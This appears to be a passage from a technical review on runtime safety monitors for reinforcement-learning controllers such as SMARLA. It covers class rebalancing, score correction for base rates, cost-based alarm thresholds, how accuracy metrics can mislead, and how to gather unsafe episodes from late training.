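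SMOTE, the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique, makes new unsafe examples instead of copying old ones. It takes an unsafe example x_i, picks one of its five nearest unsafe neighbours x_j, and places a new point at a random position on the line between them:

$$x_{new} = x_i + \lambda(x_j - x_i), \quad 0 \leq \lambda \leq 1$$

Interpolation suits measurements such as speed and distance better than SMARLA's rows of zeros and ones. Suppose one crash visited abstract states 3 and 8 and another visited 3 and 12. With λ at 0.4, the synthetic crash has a value of 1 for state 3, 0.6 for state 8 and 0.4 for state 12, but a real episode can only have values of 0 or 1. A version for categorical data exists, but it can still combine states that no real run would pass through together.

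A large number of features is a further obstacle. Intharah and colleagues cite earlier work on data with many features, in which SMOTE failed to reduce the bias towards the common class for most classifiers and did worse than random undersampling. Half of the datasets in their survey whose size was reported had nine features or fewer, so the published successes are weak evidence for how well the methods work with 1,659 or 13,171 features.

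If the developer copies or interpolates episodes before setting the test episodes aside, near-copies of test crashes end up in the training set. Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of SMOTE applications resample the whole dataset before splitting it. They also describe a review of preterm birth research, which found more than 20 studies whose near-perfect scores fell sharply when the reviewers split the data before oversampling.

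### Correcting scores for the real base rate

A monitor trained on balanced data reports the risk in a world where half of all episodes are unsafe. If the controller fails far less often in service, the developer can convert the score by multiplying its odds by the ratio of the deployment odds to the training odds:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi_d/(1-\pi_d)}{\pi_t/(1-\pi_t)}$$

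Here p is the monitor's score, p′ the corrected score, π_t the share of unsafe episodes in training and π_d the base rate in deployment.

If a monitor trained on balanced data gives a score of 0.90 and the base rate in deployment is 1 in 1,000, the score's odds are 9, the training odds are 1 and the deployment odds are 1/999. Multiplying the score's odds by the ratio of deployment odds to training odds gives corrected odds of 9/999. That is a probability of about 0.9%, so more than 99 in 100 alarms at this score would be false. Scores from unbalanced training data need the same correction if the base rate differs in deployment. For the highway training set, which is 5.6% unsafe, a score of 50% corresponds to about 1.7% at a base rate of 1 in 1,000.

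Elkan proves the correction under the assumption that only the base rate changes. This means that both unsafe and safe episodes in service must look like their counterparts in training. Random undersampling and random copying satisfy this assumption. Deliberately collected failures may violate it, because a search method that finds many crashes of one kind changes the mix of crashes as well as their number.

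The correction also assumes that the scores are calibrated for the training data, meaning that about 30% of the episodes that score 30% should be unsafe. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to check how much of the damage from rebalancing is explained by the formula. The study trained medical risk models on ten datasets covering 605,842 patients, with and without balancing, and reported each model's calibration intercept. The intercept measures systematic error in log odds. Its ideal value is 0, and a negative value indicates that the model overestimates risk. If balancing only changed the base rate, it should move the intercept by −ln((1 − π)/π), where π is the natural share. The expected shifts below are calculated from the shares in four of the tasks.

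| Task and model | Natural share | Expected shift | Original intercept | Intercept after undersampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevated ketones, logistic regression | 21.6% | −1.29 | −0.09 | −1.38 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −0.09 | −1.83 |
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | 0.05 | −2.12 |
| Death within 48 hours in intensive care, gradient boosting | 4.6% | −3.03 | −0.05 | −3.16 |

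The match is close, so in these tasks the formula would remove nearly all of the systematic overestimate. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction* (Piccininni et al., 2024) tested this kind of correction in simulations and on data from a stroke trial. Models trained on balanced data were very poorly calibrated, and correcting them generally improved their calibration.

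SMOTE breaks the assumption because it changes what unsafe examples look like as well as how many there are. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, measured the effect using expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed risk across ten bins of predictions. For gradient boosting with SMOTE, applying the formula barely changed the error (0.090 before, 0.096 after). Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from scores to observed risks on held-out data, reduced it to 0.026.

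Recalibration on held-out data takes unsafe episodes away from training. Liu reserved 30% of the training data for it, which in the highway set would remove about 67 of the 222 crashes. Checking low risks also requires many episodes, since a group with a true risk of 0.9% needs about 1,100 episodes to contain ten unsafe ones. Good calibration alone does not make a monitor useful, because a monitor that gives every episode the base rate is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a dangerous run from a safe one.

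### Choosing the alarm threshold from costs

A corrected risk of 0.9% sounds too low for an alarm, but whether it is depends on the costs. If the monitor stays quiet, the expected cost is p × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of a missed violation. If it raises an alarm, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false, where C_false is the cost of a false alarm. The alarm is the cheaper choice when p exceeds

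$$p^* = \frac{C_{false}}{C_{false} + C_{miss}}$$

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should raise an alarm when the risk exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. A risk of 0.9% is well above that threshold. Raising no alarm would have an expected loss of 8.9 units, compared with 0.99 for raising one, so an alarm is the better choice even though it will almost certainly be false. This would no longer hold if a miss were less than 111 times as bad as a false alarm.

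Balanced training with a 50% threshold implicitly treats a miss as worse than a false alarm by a factor equal to the ratio of safe to unsafe episodes. That ratio is 17 for the highway data and 999 at a base rate of 1 in 1,000. If developers balance their data by habit, the controller's failure rate therefore determines how cautious the monitor will be.

Elkan warns that people often write down costs that contradict each other because they measure them from different starting points. His example is a bank that refuses a loan. Its cash flow is the same whether the applicant would have repaid or not, so the two costs of refusing must be equal. An emergency stop is similar, since it delays the passengers whether or not a crash was coming. If every stop costs C_stop and prevents a violation with probability e, the threshold becomes

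$$p^* = \frac{C_{stop}}{e \times C_{miss}}$$

With a cost ratio of 1,000 and a stop that works half the time (e = 0.5), the threshold rises to 0.2%. The stop becomes less likely to work as the crash approaches, so a late alarm needs a higher risk to justify it.

The rule can also show that the assumed costs are unrealistic. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and a cost ratio of 1,000, an ordinary episode's probability of being unsafe is already at the threshold before the monitor processes any data. If these costs were right, the controller would barely be worth running. Operators who run it anyway must value the service more than the costs imply, and should revise the costs before using them to set a threshold.

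Zolfagharian and colleagues tested thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. The lowest gave earlier alarms and fewer misses but more false alarms. They judged 50% the best balance but advised developers to repeat the test for their own system. All three thresholds are far above the one that a cost ratio of 1,000 would imply. A threshold that low depends on accurate scores near zero, but a forest trained on a couple of hundred violations has little evidence for distinguishing a risk of 0.1% from one of 1%.

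### What experiments with resampling have found

The strongest evidence for resampling comes from a 2019 benchmark by György Kovács, which Intharah and colleagues describe. He ran 85 oversampling methods on 104 datasets with four kinds of classifier. With SMOTE, the average area under the ROC curve rose from 0.812 to 0.881 for decision trees and from 0.857 to 0.900 for support vector machines. This area is the chance that a classifier ranks a random unsafe example above a random safe one, so shifting the threshold alone cannot raise it. However, the benchmark did not include class weights or a strong ensemble, such as a well-built forest.

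In their own comparison, Intharah and colleagues found that SMOTE made no significant difference to the area under the ROC curve for stronger classifiers (random forests and gradient boosting). They also used the geometric mean of recall and the share of safe examples correctly classified, a score that depends heavily on the threshold. Tuning the threshold on the original data beat SMOTE on this score by about 0.04. The apparent benefit of resampling for these models thus comes mostly from moving the threshold, which developers can do directly.

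Medical researchers reached similar conclusions. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) tested logistic regression in simulations and on ovarian cancer diagnosis. Undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE all made the models strongly overestimate risk, without improving how they ranked patients. *The Harms of Class Imbalance Corrections for Machine Learning Based Prediction Models* (Carriero and colleagues, 2025) used simulations to extend the test to other machine-learning methods. In every scenario, models trained without rebalancing were calibrated at least as well as the rebalanced models, whose calibration could not always be repaired afterwards.

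The case closest to SMARLA is a random forest in the study by Andersen and colleagues, which predicted low blood sugar in intensive care from 3.7 million readings, 1.85% of them low. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better.

| Training data | Area under ROC curve | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.88 | 0.016 |
| Random oversampling | 0.86 | 0.017 |
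| SMOTE | 0.88 | 0.020 |
| Random undersampling | 0.91 | 0.118 |

Undersampling gave the best ranking and by far the worst probabilities. Predicting 1.85% for every reading would have given a Brier score of about 0.018, much better than the undersampled forest's and only slightly worse than the original's. Copying rare cases changed the Brier score very little, as one would expect if the trees' leaves were nearly pure. A developer who only needs a ranking, and will set the threshold afterwards, might reasonably choose undersampling here. But this forest had some 68,000 low readings, far more rare cases than any monitor discussed so far, so it could discard common cases and still have enough data to train on.

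Liu tested a much smaller dataset, with 34 positive examples among 2,417. Undersampling raised the calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395, and Liu attributes most of the damage to the tiny training set of about 50 examples. Liu's evidence is a control model trained on a balanced random sample of the same size, which had an error of 0.397. But undersampling also produces a balanced random sample of that size, so the control repeats the experiment and cannot separate the effect of having few examples from the effect of distorting the share of positives. The distorted share alone could produce an error this large. A model that learned nothing from balanced data would give every case a 50% probability of being positive, and with 1.4% of cases positive, its error would be about 0.49.

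All of these experiments used tables of independent cases, many of them medical. A monitor instead scores the same episode repeatedly as it unfolds, and none of the experiments tested how rebalancing affects the timing of its alarms.

### Which shortage each technique addresses

| Technique | Small share of unsafe episodes | Small number of unsafe episodes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold moving | Addresses it | No effect | Needs reliable scores near the threshold |
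| Class weights | Address it | No effect | May do little in fully grown trees |
| Undersampling | Addresses it | No effect | Discards safe episodes, including near misses |
| Random oversampling | Addresses it | No effect | Can make trees agree more than the evidence justifies |
| SMOTE | Addresses it | Helps only if the synthetic failures are realistic | Can create impossible episodes |
| Prior correction | Corrects scores when the share changes | No effect | Assumes the same kinds of episodes in service |
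| Fewer or broader features | No effect | Reduces how much the classifier must learn | Can merge dangerous states with harmless ones |
| New unsafe episodes | Address it | Address it | May differ from the failures of the final policy |

Elkan advises training on the data as they are and then setting the threshold from the estimated probabilities. This is a sensible default for a monitor like SMARLA, and it takes very little effort to try because the developer can compare thresholds without retraining the forest. Undersampling is an alternative worth testing when safe episodes are plentiful. If the monitor still misses violations at every threshold that operators would tolerate, more rebalancing is unlikely to help, and the developer needs better features or new unsafe episodes.

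## How to read a monitor's accuracy figures

Before deciding whether to look for more unsafe episodes, developers need to know how many violations their monitor misses. This can be hard to tell from published scores because most test episodes are safe. When every episode counts equally, a monitor that misses a third of the crashes can still score above 95%.

### SMARLA's test results

Zolfagharian and colleagues tested SMARLA on 1,000 new episodes of each task. In the table below, an episode counts as flagged if the upper end of the monitor's interval reached 50% at any point. The percentages are calculated from the counts.

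| Task | Violations caught | Recall | False alarms | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 99 of 99 | 100% | 11 of 901 | 1.2% | 90% |
| Mountain-Car | 132 of 132 | 100% | 2 of 868 | 0.2% | 99% |
| Highway Driving | 40 of 59 | 68% | 46 of 941 | 4.9% | 47% |

At least nine in ten alarms were true in Cart-Pole and Mountain-Car, but slightly more than half of the highway alarms were false.

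The scores that the paper gives most prominence look far more alike.

| Task | Time step | Precision | Recall | Weighted F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 59 | 98.4% | 98.4% | 98.4% | 95% |
| Mountain-Car | 50 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| Highway Driving | 10 | 96.3% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 82.1% |
| Highway Driving, visit counts | 20 | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 91.9% |

A monitor can have a recall of 96.6% and still catch only 68% of collisions, because the recall figure averages over safe and unsafe episodes and describes the monitor's output at a single time step.

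### The monitor that always answers "safe"

A monitor that never raises an alarm can still be right about most episodes. Its accuracy, the share of all episodes it classifies correctly, is 94.1% on the highway test.

Compared with this always-safe monitor, a real one gains a correct answer for every violation it catches and loses one for every false alarm. Its accuracy is therefore higher only if its catches outnumber its false alarms, which means its precision is above 50%. SMARLA, with 40 catches and 46 false alarms, classifies 935 of the 1,000 episodes correctly, so its accuracy of 93.5% is lower than the always-safe monitor's.

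This is a flaw in accuracy as a measure more than in SMARLA, because accuracy gives a missed collision and a false alarm the same weight. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, the total weighted error is 590 for the always-safe monitor and 236 for SMARLA.

### Weighted and macro scores

Precision and recall usually describe the unsafe class, but an analyst can also compute them for the safe class. Safe-class recall is the share of safe episodes without an alarm, and safe-class precision is the share of episodes without an alarm that stayed safe. The F1 score combines the two figures for one class into their harmonic mean:

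$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A class's F1 score is the harmonic mean of its precision and recall. This mean stays close to the lower of the two, so a class needs both to be high to score well. The macro F1 score is the plain average of the two classes' F1 scores. The weighted F1 score is an average that weights each class by its number of episodes.

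The always-safe monitor has an F1 score of 0 for the unsafe class. For the safe class, its precision is 94.1% and its recall is 100%, which gives an F1 score of 97.0%. The failure on the unsafe class is obvious from the monitor's macro F1 of 48.5%, but not from its weighted F1, which is 0.941 × 97.0%, or about 91%.

Weighted recall is simply accuracy under another name. Suppose the test has n₁ unsafe and n₀ safe episodes, N in total, and the monitor classifies c₁ and c₀ of them correctly. Then

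$$\text{weighted recall} = \frac{n_1}{N}\cdot\frac{c_1}{n_1} + \frac{n_0}{N}\cdot\frac{c_0}{n_0} = \frac{c_1 + c_0}{N}$$

The class sizes cancel out. The highway monitor missed 19 of 59 collisions, but a reader who mistook its 96.6% figure for the share of collisions caught would expect about 2 misses.

Zolfagharian and colleagues report weighted scores to show how the monitor performs in realistic conditions, where the data are imbalanced, and the macro score to give both classes equal importance. When they write "F1-score" without a qualifier, they mean the macro version. Their reason for using the macro score is sound, but their reason for using weighted scores is weaker, because a weighted score approaches the score for safe episodes alone as violations become rarer.

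### One time step or the whole episode

An accuracy score at step 10 depends on which episodes have a risk estimate above the threshold at that step. In use, an estimate that crosses the threshold at step 3 and drops back by step 10 would already have triggered the brakes, so a user needs to know whether the monitor raised an alarm at any point.

Counting errors at step 10 gives very different results from counting them over whole episodes. An accuracy of 96.6% at step 10 implies 34 errors in 1,000 episodes, fewer than the 46 false alarms alone over whole episodes. Readers can also reconstruct the step-10 errors from the published scores. Counts of 33 collisions caught, 26 missed and 8 false alarms reproduce all four highway scores at that step to within 0.1 percentage points.

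| Highway Driving | Always "safe" | SMARLA at step 10 | SMARLA, any alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions caught | 0 | 33 | 40 |
| Collisions missed | 59 | 26 | 19 |
| False alarms | 0 | 8 | 46 |
| Accuracy | 94.1% | 96.6% | 93.5% |
| Weighted F1 | 91.2% | 96.4% | 94.1% |
| Macro F1 | 48.5% | 82.1% | 75.8% |

The difference is even larger for the version of SMARLA that counts visits to each abstract state. Its scores at step 20 exactly match 50 unsafe episodes caught, 9 missed and 9 false alarms, but over whole episodes it raised 67 false alarms.

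The last column of the table assumes that the 40 catches and the 46 false alarms come from the same alarm rule, which the paper leaves unclear. It describes a rule that uses the upper end of the interval, but its step-by-step scores match those it later gives for the mean probability. The mean-probability rule gave 40 false alarms, so 40 catches would give it an accuracy of 94.1%, the same as the always-safe monitor. The 40 might also count only the collisions whose scores were above the threshold when the episode ended, in which case the monitor may have flagged others earlier. With 46 false alarms, the upper-end rule would need at least 47 catches to beat the always-safe monitor on accuracy.

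### Warning time

Under the upper-end rule, SMARLA's alarms came on average 104 steps before the violation in Cart-Pole (minimum 67), 74 steps before in Mountain-Car (minimum 57) and 3 steps before in Highway Driving (minimum 1).

These averages cover only the violations the monitor caught. In Highway Driving, it missed 19 collisions, and counting each as zero steps of warning lowers the average from 3.07 to 2.08.

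Leaving missed collisions out of the average alarm time can make a slower alarm rule look faster. In any episode, the lower end of the interval can't reach the threshold before the upper end does. Yet the average highway alarm came at step 3.60 under the lower-end rule and 4.02 under the upper-end rule. The lower-end rule must have missed some collisions that the upper-end rule caught late, and its average is lower because it excludes those episodes.

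The timing of the highway alarms also makes the step-10 scores look less useful. The average alarm came at step 4, with 3 steps to go, so the collisions the monitor caught happened at about step 7 on average. Many of them had probably already happened by step 10. Zolfagharian and colleagues write that at step 15 an average of 48% of the episode remains before the unsafe state, which is hard to reconcile with these times.

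A more useful figure is the share of unsafe episodes that the monitor flags early enough for the fallback to work. If a car needs three steps to brake, an alarm one step before the collision should count as a miss.

### The same monitor at a lower base rate

Precision falls with the base rate, which in service should be far below the 5.9% of the highway test. With base rate π, recall R and false-alarm rate F,

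$$\text{precision} = \frac{R\,\pi}{R\,\pi + F\,(1-\pi)}$$

The table applies SMARLA's highway rates to a million episodes.

| Base rate | Unsafe episodes | Caught | False alarms | True alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9% (the test set) | 59,000 | 40,000 | 46,000 | 1 in 2.2 |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 6,780 | 48,395 | 1 in 8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 678 | 48,835 | 1 in 73 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 68 | 48,879 | 1 in 720 |

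An operator running 1,000 episodes a day at the lowest of these base rates would get about 49 false alarms a day and one true alarm every two weeks. By the rule in the previous section, acting on these alarms makes sense only if a miss is at least 720 times as bad as a false alarm. For half of the alarms to be true, the monitor could raise only one false alarm in about 14,700 safe episodes, whereas SMARLA raised one in 20. Even for the Mountain-Car monitor, which had perfect recall and two false alarms in the whole test, only one alarm in 24 would be true.

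The calculation uses the same recall and false-alarm rate for the better controller, but both could change. Its safe episodes could be calmer and trigger fewer false alarms, and its remaining failures could be more unusual and harder to predict.

The macro F1 score can still mislead when unsafe episodes are rare, because it includes precision, which depends on the base rate. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, SMARLA's highway rates give a macro F1 of 48.9%, while a monitor that labels every episode safe gets 50.0%.

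Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of safe episodes without an alarm, has the opposite weakness. It is 81% for SMARLA at every base rate, so it does not show the large number of false alarms. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which describes a competition to detect early abnormal growths in the oesophagus, warns that even a low false-positive rate can produce a prohibitive number of false alarms when the condition is rare.

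### ROC curves and precision–recall curves

All the figures so far depend on one alarm threshold, whereas a curve shows performance at every threshold. To draw a curve for whole episodes, the developer scores each episode by the highest risk estimate it reached, since that estimate determines whether the episode would have triggered an alarm.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate, and a precision–recall curve plots precision against recall. Analysts often summarise either curve by the area under it, which is 1 for a perfect monitor. A monitor that guesses at random has an ROC area of 0.5, but its precision–recall area equals the base rate, which is about 0.06 for the highway test.

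Researchers disagree about whether ROC or precision–recall curves are better suited to rare events. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argued for precision–recall curves by simulating classifiers on 1,000 positive cases with either 1,000 or 10,000 negative ones. Each classifier's ROC curve was the same on both datasets. At one point on the curve, a classifier found 500 positives in each dataset, but it produced 160 false positives in the balanced one and 1,600 in the other, so its precision fell from 76% to 24%.

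In a re-test of programs that search for microRNA genes, the data contained 111 real genes and 13,444 false candidates. The program with the best ROC area, 0.886, had a precision–recall area of only 0.054. Another program had a lower ROC area, 0.772, but a higher precision–recall area, 0.106.

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, reply that the ROC curve hides nothing, because anyone who knows the base rate can calculate precision from a point on the curve with the formula in the previous subsection. They fault the precision–recall area for mixing the quality of the classifier with the composition of the test set. In an example from *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026), average precision, a common estimate of the precision–recall area, dropped from 0.884 to 0.354 when the share of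 positives fell from 50% to 1%, while the ROC area stayed at 0.866.

Richardson and colleagues tried to correct the precision–recall area for the base rate by subtracting the random baseline, dividing by it and rescaling. None of these corrections worked, because the effect of the base rate depends on the classifier. Precision–recall areas from SMARLA's three tasks would therefore not be comparable with each other, since the share of unsafe episodes in their test sets ranges from 5.9% to 13.2%.

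The advice to prefer precision–recall for imbalanced data is still in circulation, for example in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026). McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claimed the precision–recall area was better for such data, 167 of them without a citation. They prove that the two areas differ in which errors they penalise most. If t is the score of a randomly chosen unsafe episode, F(t) the false-alarm rate at that threshold and A(t) the share of all episodes scoring above it, then

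$$\text{ROC area} = 1 - E[F(t)]$$

$$\text{precision–recall area} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,E\!\left[\frac{F(t)}{A(t)}\right]$$

where E is the average over unsafe episodes. Dividing by A(t) gives the most weight to false alarms at high thresholds, where alarms are rare.

A monitor with higher average precision can still raise more false alarms when an operator has to catch every violation. In an invented example, two monitors rank ten episodes from most to least risky, and two of the episodes are unsafe. Monitor X puts the unsafe ones in places 1 and 8, and monitor Y puts them in places 4 and 5. Both have an ROC area of 0.625. Average precision is 0.625 for X and 0.325 for Y, but an operator who has to catch both violations would get six false alarms from X and only three from Y.

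McDermott and colleagues recommend the ROC area when misses are harmful and the precision–recall area when false positives are. Safety monitors seem to fit the first case, but the full ROC area also counts performance at false-alarm rates that no operator would accept, such as 50%. Richardson and colleagues propose measuring the area only up to a chosen false-alarm rate, and they use 10%. Even that may be too high for a monitor in service, and recall at the highest false-alarm rate the operator will tolerate is easier to interpret.

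The precision–recall area can also favour some operating conditions over others. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups, with 5% and 1% positives, and repeatedly made the small change to the ranking that most improved the overall score. When the score was precision–recall area, this favoured the 5% group, and in one version the ranking within the 1% group got worse. If a car crashes more often at night than by day, a developer who selects monitors by this area may get one that works well at night and poorly by day.

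*Resolving power* (2023), a comparison of such summary scores, notes that precision–recall curves are imprecise estimates when samples are small and classes are strongly imbalanced. Most monitor tests meet both conditions. The paper adds that the two areas rank classifiers the same way when one classifier's curve is better throughout, but can disagree when the curves cross. Plotting the curves is therefore worthwhile even if a developer plans to report only an area.

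### Measuring what an alarm changes

Recall and precision describe the monitor's predictions, but an operator cares about what happens to the whole system. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) propose three system-level measures in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. They designed these measures for monitors that check image-recognition software, but the definitions also apply to controllers.

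They give each run a safety score S and a mission score M, which measures how much of its task the system completes. Averaged over all runs,

$$\text{Safety Gain} = S_{\text{with monitor}} - S_{\text{without}}$$

$$\text{Residual Hazard} = S_{\text{ideal}} - S_{\text{with monitor}}$$

$$\text{Availability Cost} = M_{\text{without}} - M_{\text{with monitor}}$$

where "ideal" refers to a system that makes no errors. Safety Gain and Residual Hazard add up to the hazard of the unmonitored system.

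In the simplest case, S is 0 for a violation and 1 otherwise, every correct alarm prevents the violation, and every false alarm loses one run. SMARLA's highway results then give a Safety Gain of 0.040, a Residual Hazard of 0.019 and an Availability Cost of 0.046. Safety Gain divided by the base rate of 0.059 is the recall, Residual Hazard divided by the same base rate is the miss rate, and Availability Cost divided by the share of safe episodes is the false-alarm rate.

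The measures become more informative when alarms do not always work. In the invented test from the first section, the monitor caught 8 violations in 100 episodes, missed 2 and raised 9 false alarms. Suppose 3 of the 8 correct alarms come too late, and then suppose one needless stop also causes a rear-end collision.

| | Every alarm works | Three alarms too late | One stop also causes a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
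| Recall | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Safety Gain | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Residual Hazard | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Availability Cost | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Guerin and colleagues found larger differences in a driving simulator. A pedestrian stepped out between parked cars, and the monitor could stop the car when it flagged a possible fault in the camera image or the pedestrian detector. They ran 53 simulations of 220 frames, most with a disturbance such as smoke, rain or sun flare, and scored the same monitor in two ways.

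| Scoring | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting errors in single frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Preventing accidents | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor handled about three-quarters of the hazard with little downside, according to its frame-level scores. But it prevented about 4 of 8 accidents and cut the car's driving time by 80%. The simulation ended a run at the first stop, so one false alarm could eliminate all the remaining frames. SMARLA's step-by-step scores obscure false alarms in the same way.

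A drone experiment in the same paper shows how a false alarm can be dangerous. The monitor checked possible emergency landing sites, and if it rejected all of them, the drone opened its parachute wherever it was. The monitor had a Safety Gain of 0.805 when scored on its ability to spot bad sites, but 0.108 when scored on the site where the drone came down, because rejecting a good site sometimes left only worse ones.

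These measures depend on what would have happened with and without each alarm. Developers can estimate this by re-simulating the episodes. Without a simulator, they have to assume how often a stop works and what its downsides are, but others can at least challenge those assumptions.

### What to report

*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) points out that recall, the false-alarm rate and the ROC area are not enough on their own to estimate how many false alerts to expect. *Performance metrics in machine learning* says that every threshold should be reported with the rule and data used to choose it, and any cost ratio. A report on a monitor needs both kinds of information. The table lists the minimum to include, with the corresponding figures for SMARLA's highway test.

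| Figure | SMARLA, Highway Driving |
|---|---|
| Violations caught and missed, counting any alarm during the episode | 40 and 19, though the alarm rule is uncertain |
| False alarms and safe episodes, counted the same way | 46 of 941 |
| Alarm rule and threshold, and the data used to choose them | Upper end of the interval, 50%; compared with other settings on the test episodes |
| Accuracy of the always-safe monitor, if the report gives accuracy | 94.1% (calculated) |
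| Base rate in the test and in service | 5.9% in the test; no figure for service |
| Precision and false alarms per 1,000 episodes at the service base rate | About 1 in 720, and 49, if the base rate is 1 in 10,000 (calculated) |
| Share of all violations flagged in time for the fallback to work | Not given; the average warning for caught collisions is 3 steps |

Each rate also needs a margin of error, which for recall depends on the number of unsafe test episodes.

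## Taking unsafe episodes from the controller's late training

If a monitor still misses violations with better features and a lower threshold, its developers need more unsafe episodes. The controller's training is an obvious source, because a controller fails often while it is learning. Zolfagharian and colleagues suggest this as future work, arguing that unsafe episodes from the later stages of training "align more closely with the agent's final policy".

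The paper does not specify where the later stages begin, and it does not test the proposal experimentally. The closest evidence comes from software testing, where researchers have used training records to predict which starting conditions will make a finished controller fail. These results only partly apply to monitors, because the predictors make one forecast before the episode starts, whereas a monitor updates its forecast at every step.

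### How many unsafe episodes late training can supply

Using training episodes requires no extra runs, since the controller has already completed them. The number of unsafe episodes depends on how long the controller trained, and SMARLA's controllers trained only briefly, for 70,000 to 90,000 time steps. The table below estimates how many unsafe episodes the last 30% of those steps would supply if the controller had already been failing at its final rate.

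| Task | Steps in last 30% | Average episode length | Episodes | Unsafe episodes | Already collected from final policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 21,000 | 193 | 109 | 11 | 215 |
| Mountain-Car | 27,000 | 112 | 241 | 31 | 279 |
| Highway Driving | 21,000 | 29 | 724 | 40 | 222 |

The real failure rate in late training was probably higher, because the controllers were still exploring. But it would have to be about 5 to 20 times the final rate to double the number of unsafe episodes. Running the finished controller for longer is simpler for these tasks. Another 4,000 highway episodes should produce about 222 more collisions.

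The proposal makes more sense when the finished controller rarely fails. In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) trained one controller to park a car, one to make a humanoid robot walk and one to drive a car along a track, each for about 7,000 to 11,000 episodes. After they discarded the first 30% of the records, 194 to 270 failures remained per task. Random testing of the finished controllers found about one failing configuration in 100, so finding 200 failures this way would require testing about 20,000 configurations.

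Training for each controller stopped once it had succeeded in 100 episodes in a row. The last 100 episodes therefore contained no failures, so every recorded failure came from an earlier, weaker version of the controller.

### Learning from weaker versions of the controller

Uesato and colleagues' humanoid agent fell too rarely for a classifier to learn from the agent's falls, so they trained a neural network on episodes from earlier versions of it, which fell more often.

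Each example consists of a starting condition x, a description θ of the agent at that time, and the outcome. The description gives the training iteration as a fraction of the total and, for the humanoid, how much random noise the agent was adding to its actions in order to explore. The network estimates

$$f(x,\theta) = \Pr(\text{failure} \mid x, \theta)$$

Because θ is an input, the network can learn that a posture becomes less dangerous as training goes on. Without θ, a fall by a half-trained agent would raise the network's estimate of the finished agent's risk of falling from the same posture.

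Uesato and colleagues explain why this should work with a simplified case, in which the risk is a product of two factors:

$$f(x,\theta) = g(x)\,h(\theta)$$

Here g measures how difficult the starting condition is, and h measures how prone the agent is to failure. As an invented example, let g be 0.5 for posture A and 0.1 for posture B. A weak agent with h = 0.1 falls in 5% of episodes from A and 1% from B. A strong agent with h = 0.0001 falls 1,000 times less often from both, but A is still five times as dangerous as B. If learning g takes a fixed number of falls, the weak agent produces them in about a thousandth as many episodes.

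The strong agent's h remains hard to estimate because the agent so rarely falls. A monitor needs h because it compares its prediction with a threshold. A tester searching for failures needs only the order of the predictions, which stays the same when they are all multiplied by the same number.

If the risk really is such a product, there is a way to correct the monitor's scores. Let p(x) be the probability of starting condition x. By Bayes' rule, the mix of starting conditions among unsafe episodes is

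$$p(x \mid \text{unsafe}, \theta) = \frac{p(x)\,g(x)\,h(\theta)}{\sum_{x'} p(x')\,g(x')\,h(\theta)} = \frac{p(x)\,g(x)}{\sum_{x'} p(x')\,g(x')}$$

The h cancels, so unsafe episodes have the same mix of starting conditions for weak and strong agents. The mix among safe episodes is also nearly the same for both if failures are rare. Only the base rate differs, so developers could train the monitor on late-training episodes and use the correction formula from the section on class imbalance to adjust its scores to the final policy's base rate.

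Uesato and colleagues say that the product form does not hold exactly in practice, and that their method is insufficient if the final agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones.

### Old failures as a pattern and as a list

To find failures, Uesato and colleagues drew 1,000 random tracks for a simulated car, or 10,000 random postures for the humanoid. They ran the agent on the track or posture with the highest predicted risk, and repeated both steps until the agent failed. The table gives the median number of episodes needed to find a failure, over five agents per task.

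| Task | Random testing | Replaying old failures | Predictor | Median reduction with predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | Found none | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 10,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

The restart test described earlier replayed old cases, and one of the five humanoids never fell in it. In Driving, the agents had trained on harder tracks than those in the test. Fewer than 20 of the training tracks could have occurred in the test, and none of those caused a failure. Even where the old cases no longer caused failures, the pattern across them still showed where the remaining failures were.

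The predictor was far better for searching than it would be for raising alarms. Even when it picked the riskiest of 10,000 postures, the humanoid fell in only about one of 33 runs. A monitor that raised an alarm before each of those runs would give about 32 false alarms for every true one. A real monitor also gets data as the episode unfolds, which should help, but these experiments don't measure how much.

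### Where late training begins

Researchers who learn from training records usually discard the earliest ones. Biagiola and Tonella explain that a controller acts randomly at first and fails whatever the starting condition, so those failures contain little information about its later weaknesses. Researchers vary widely in how much they discard.

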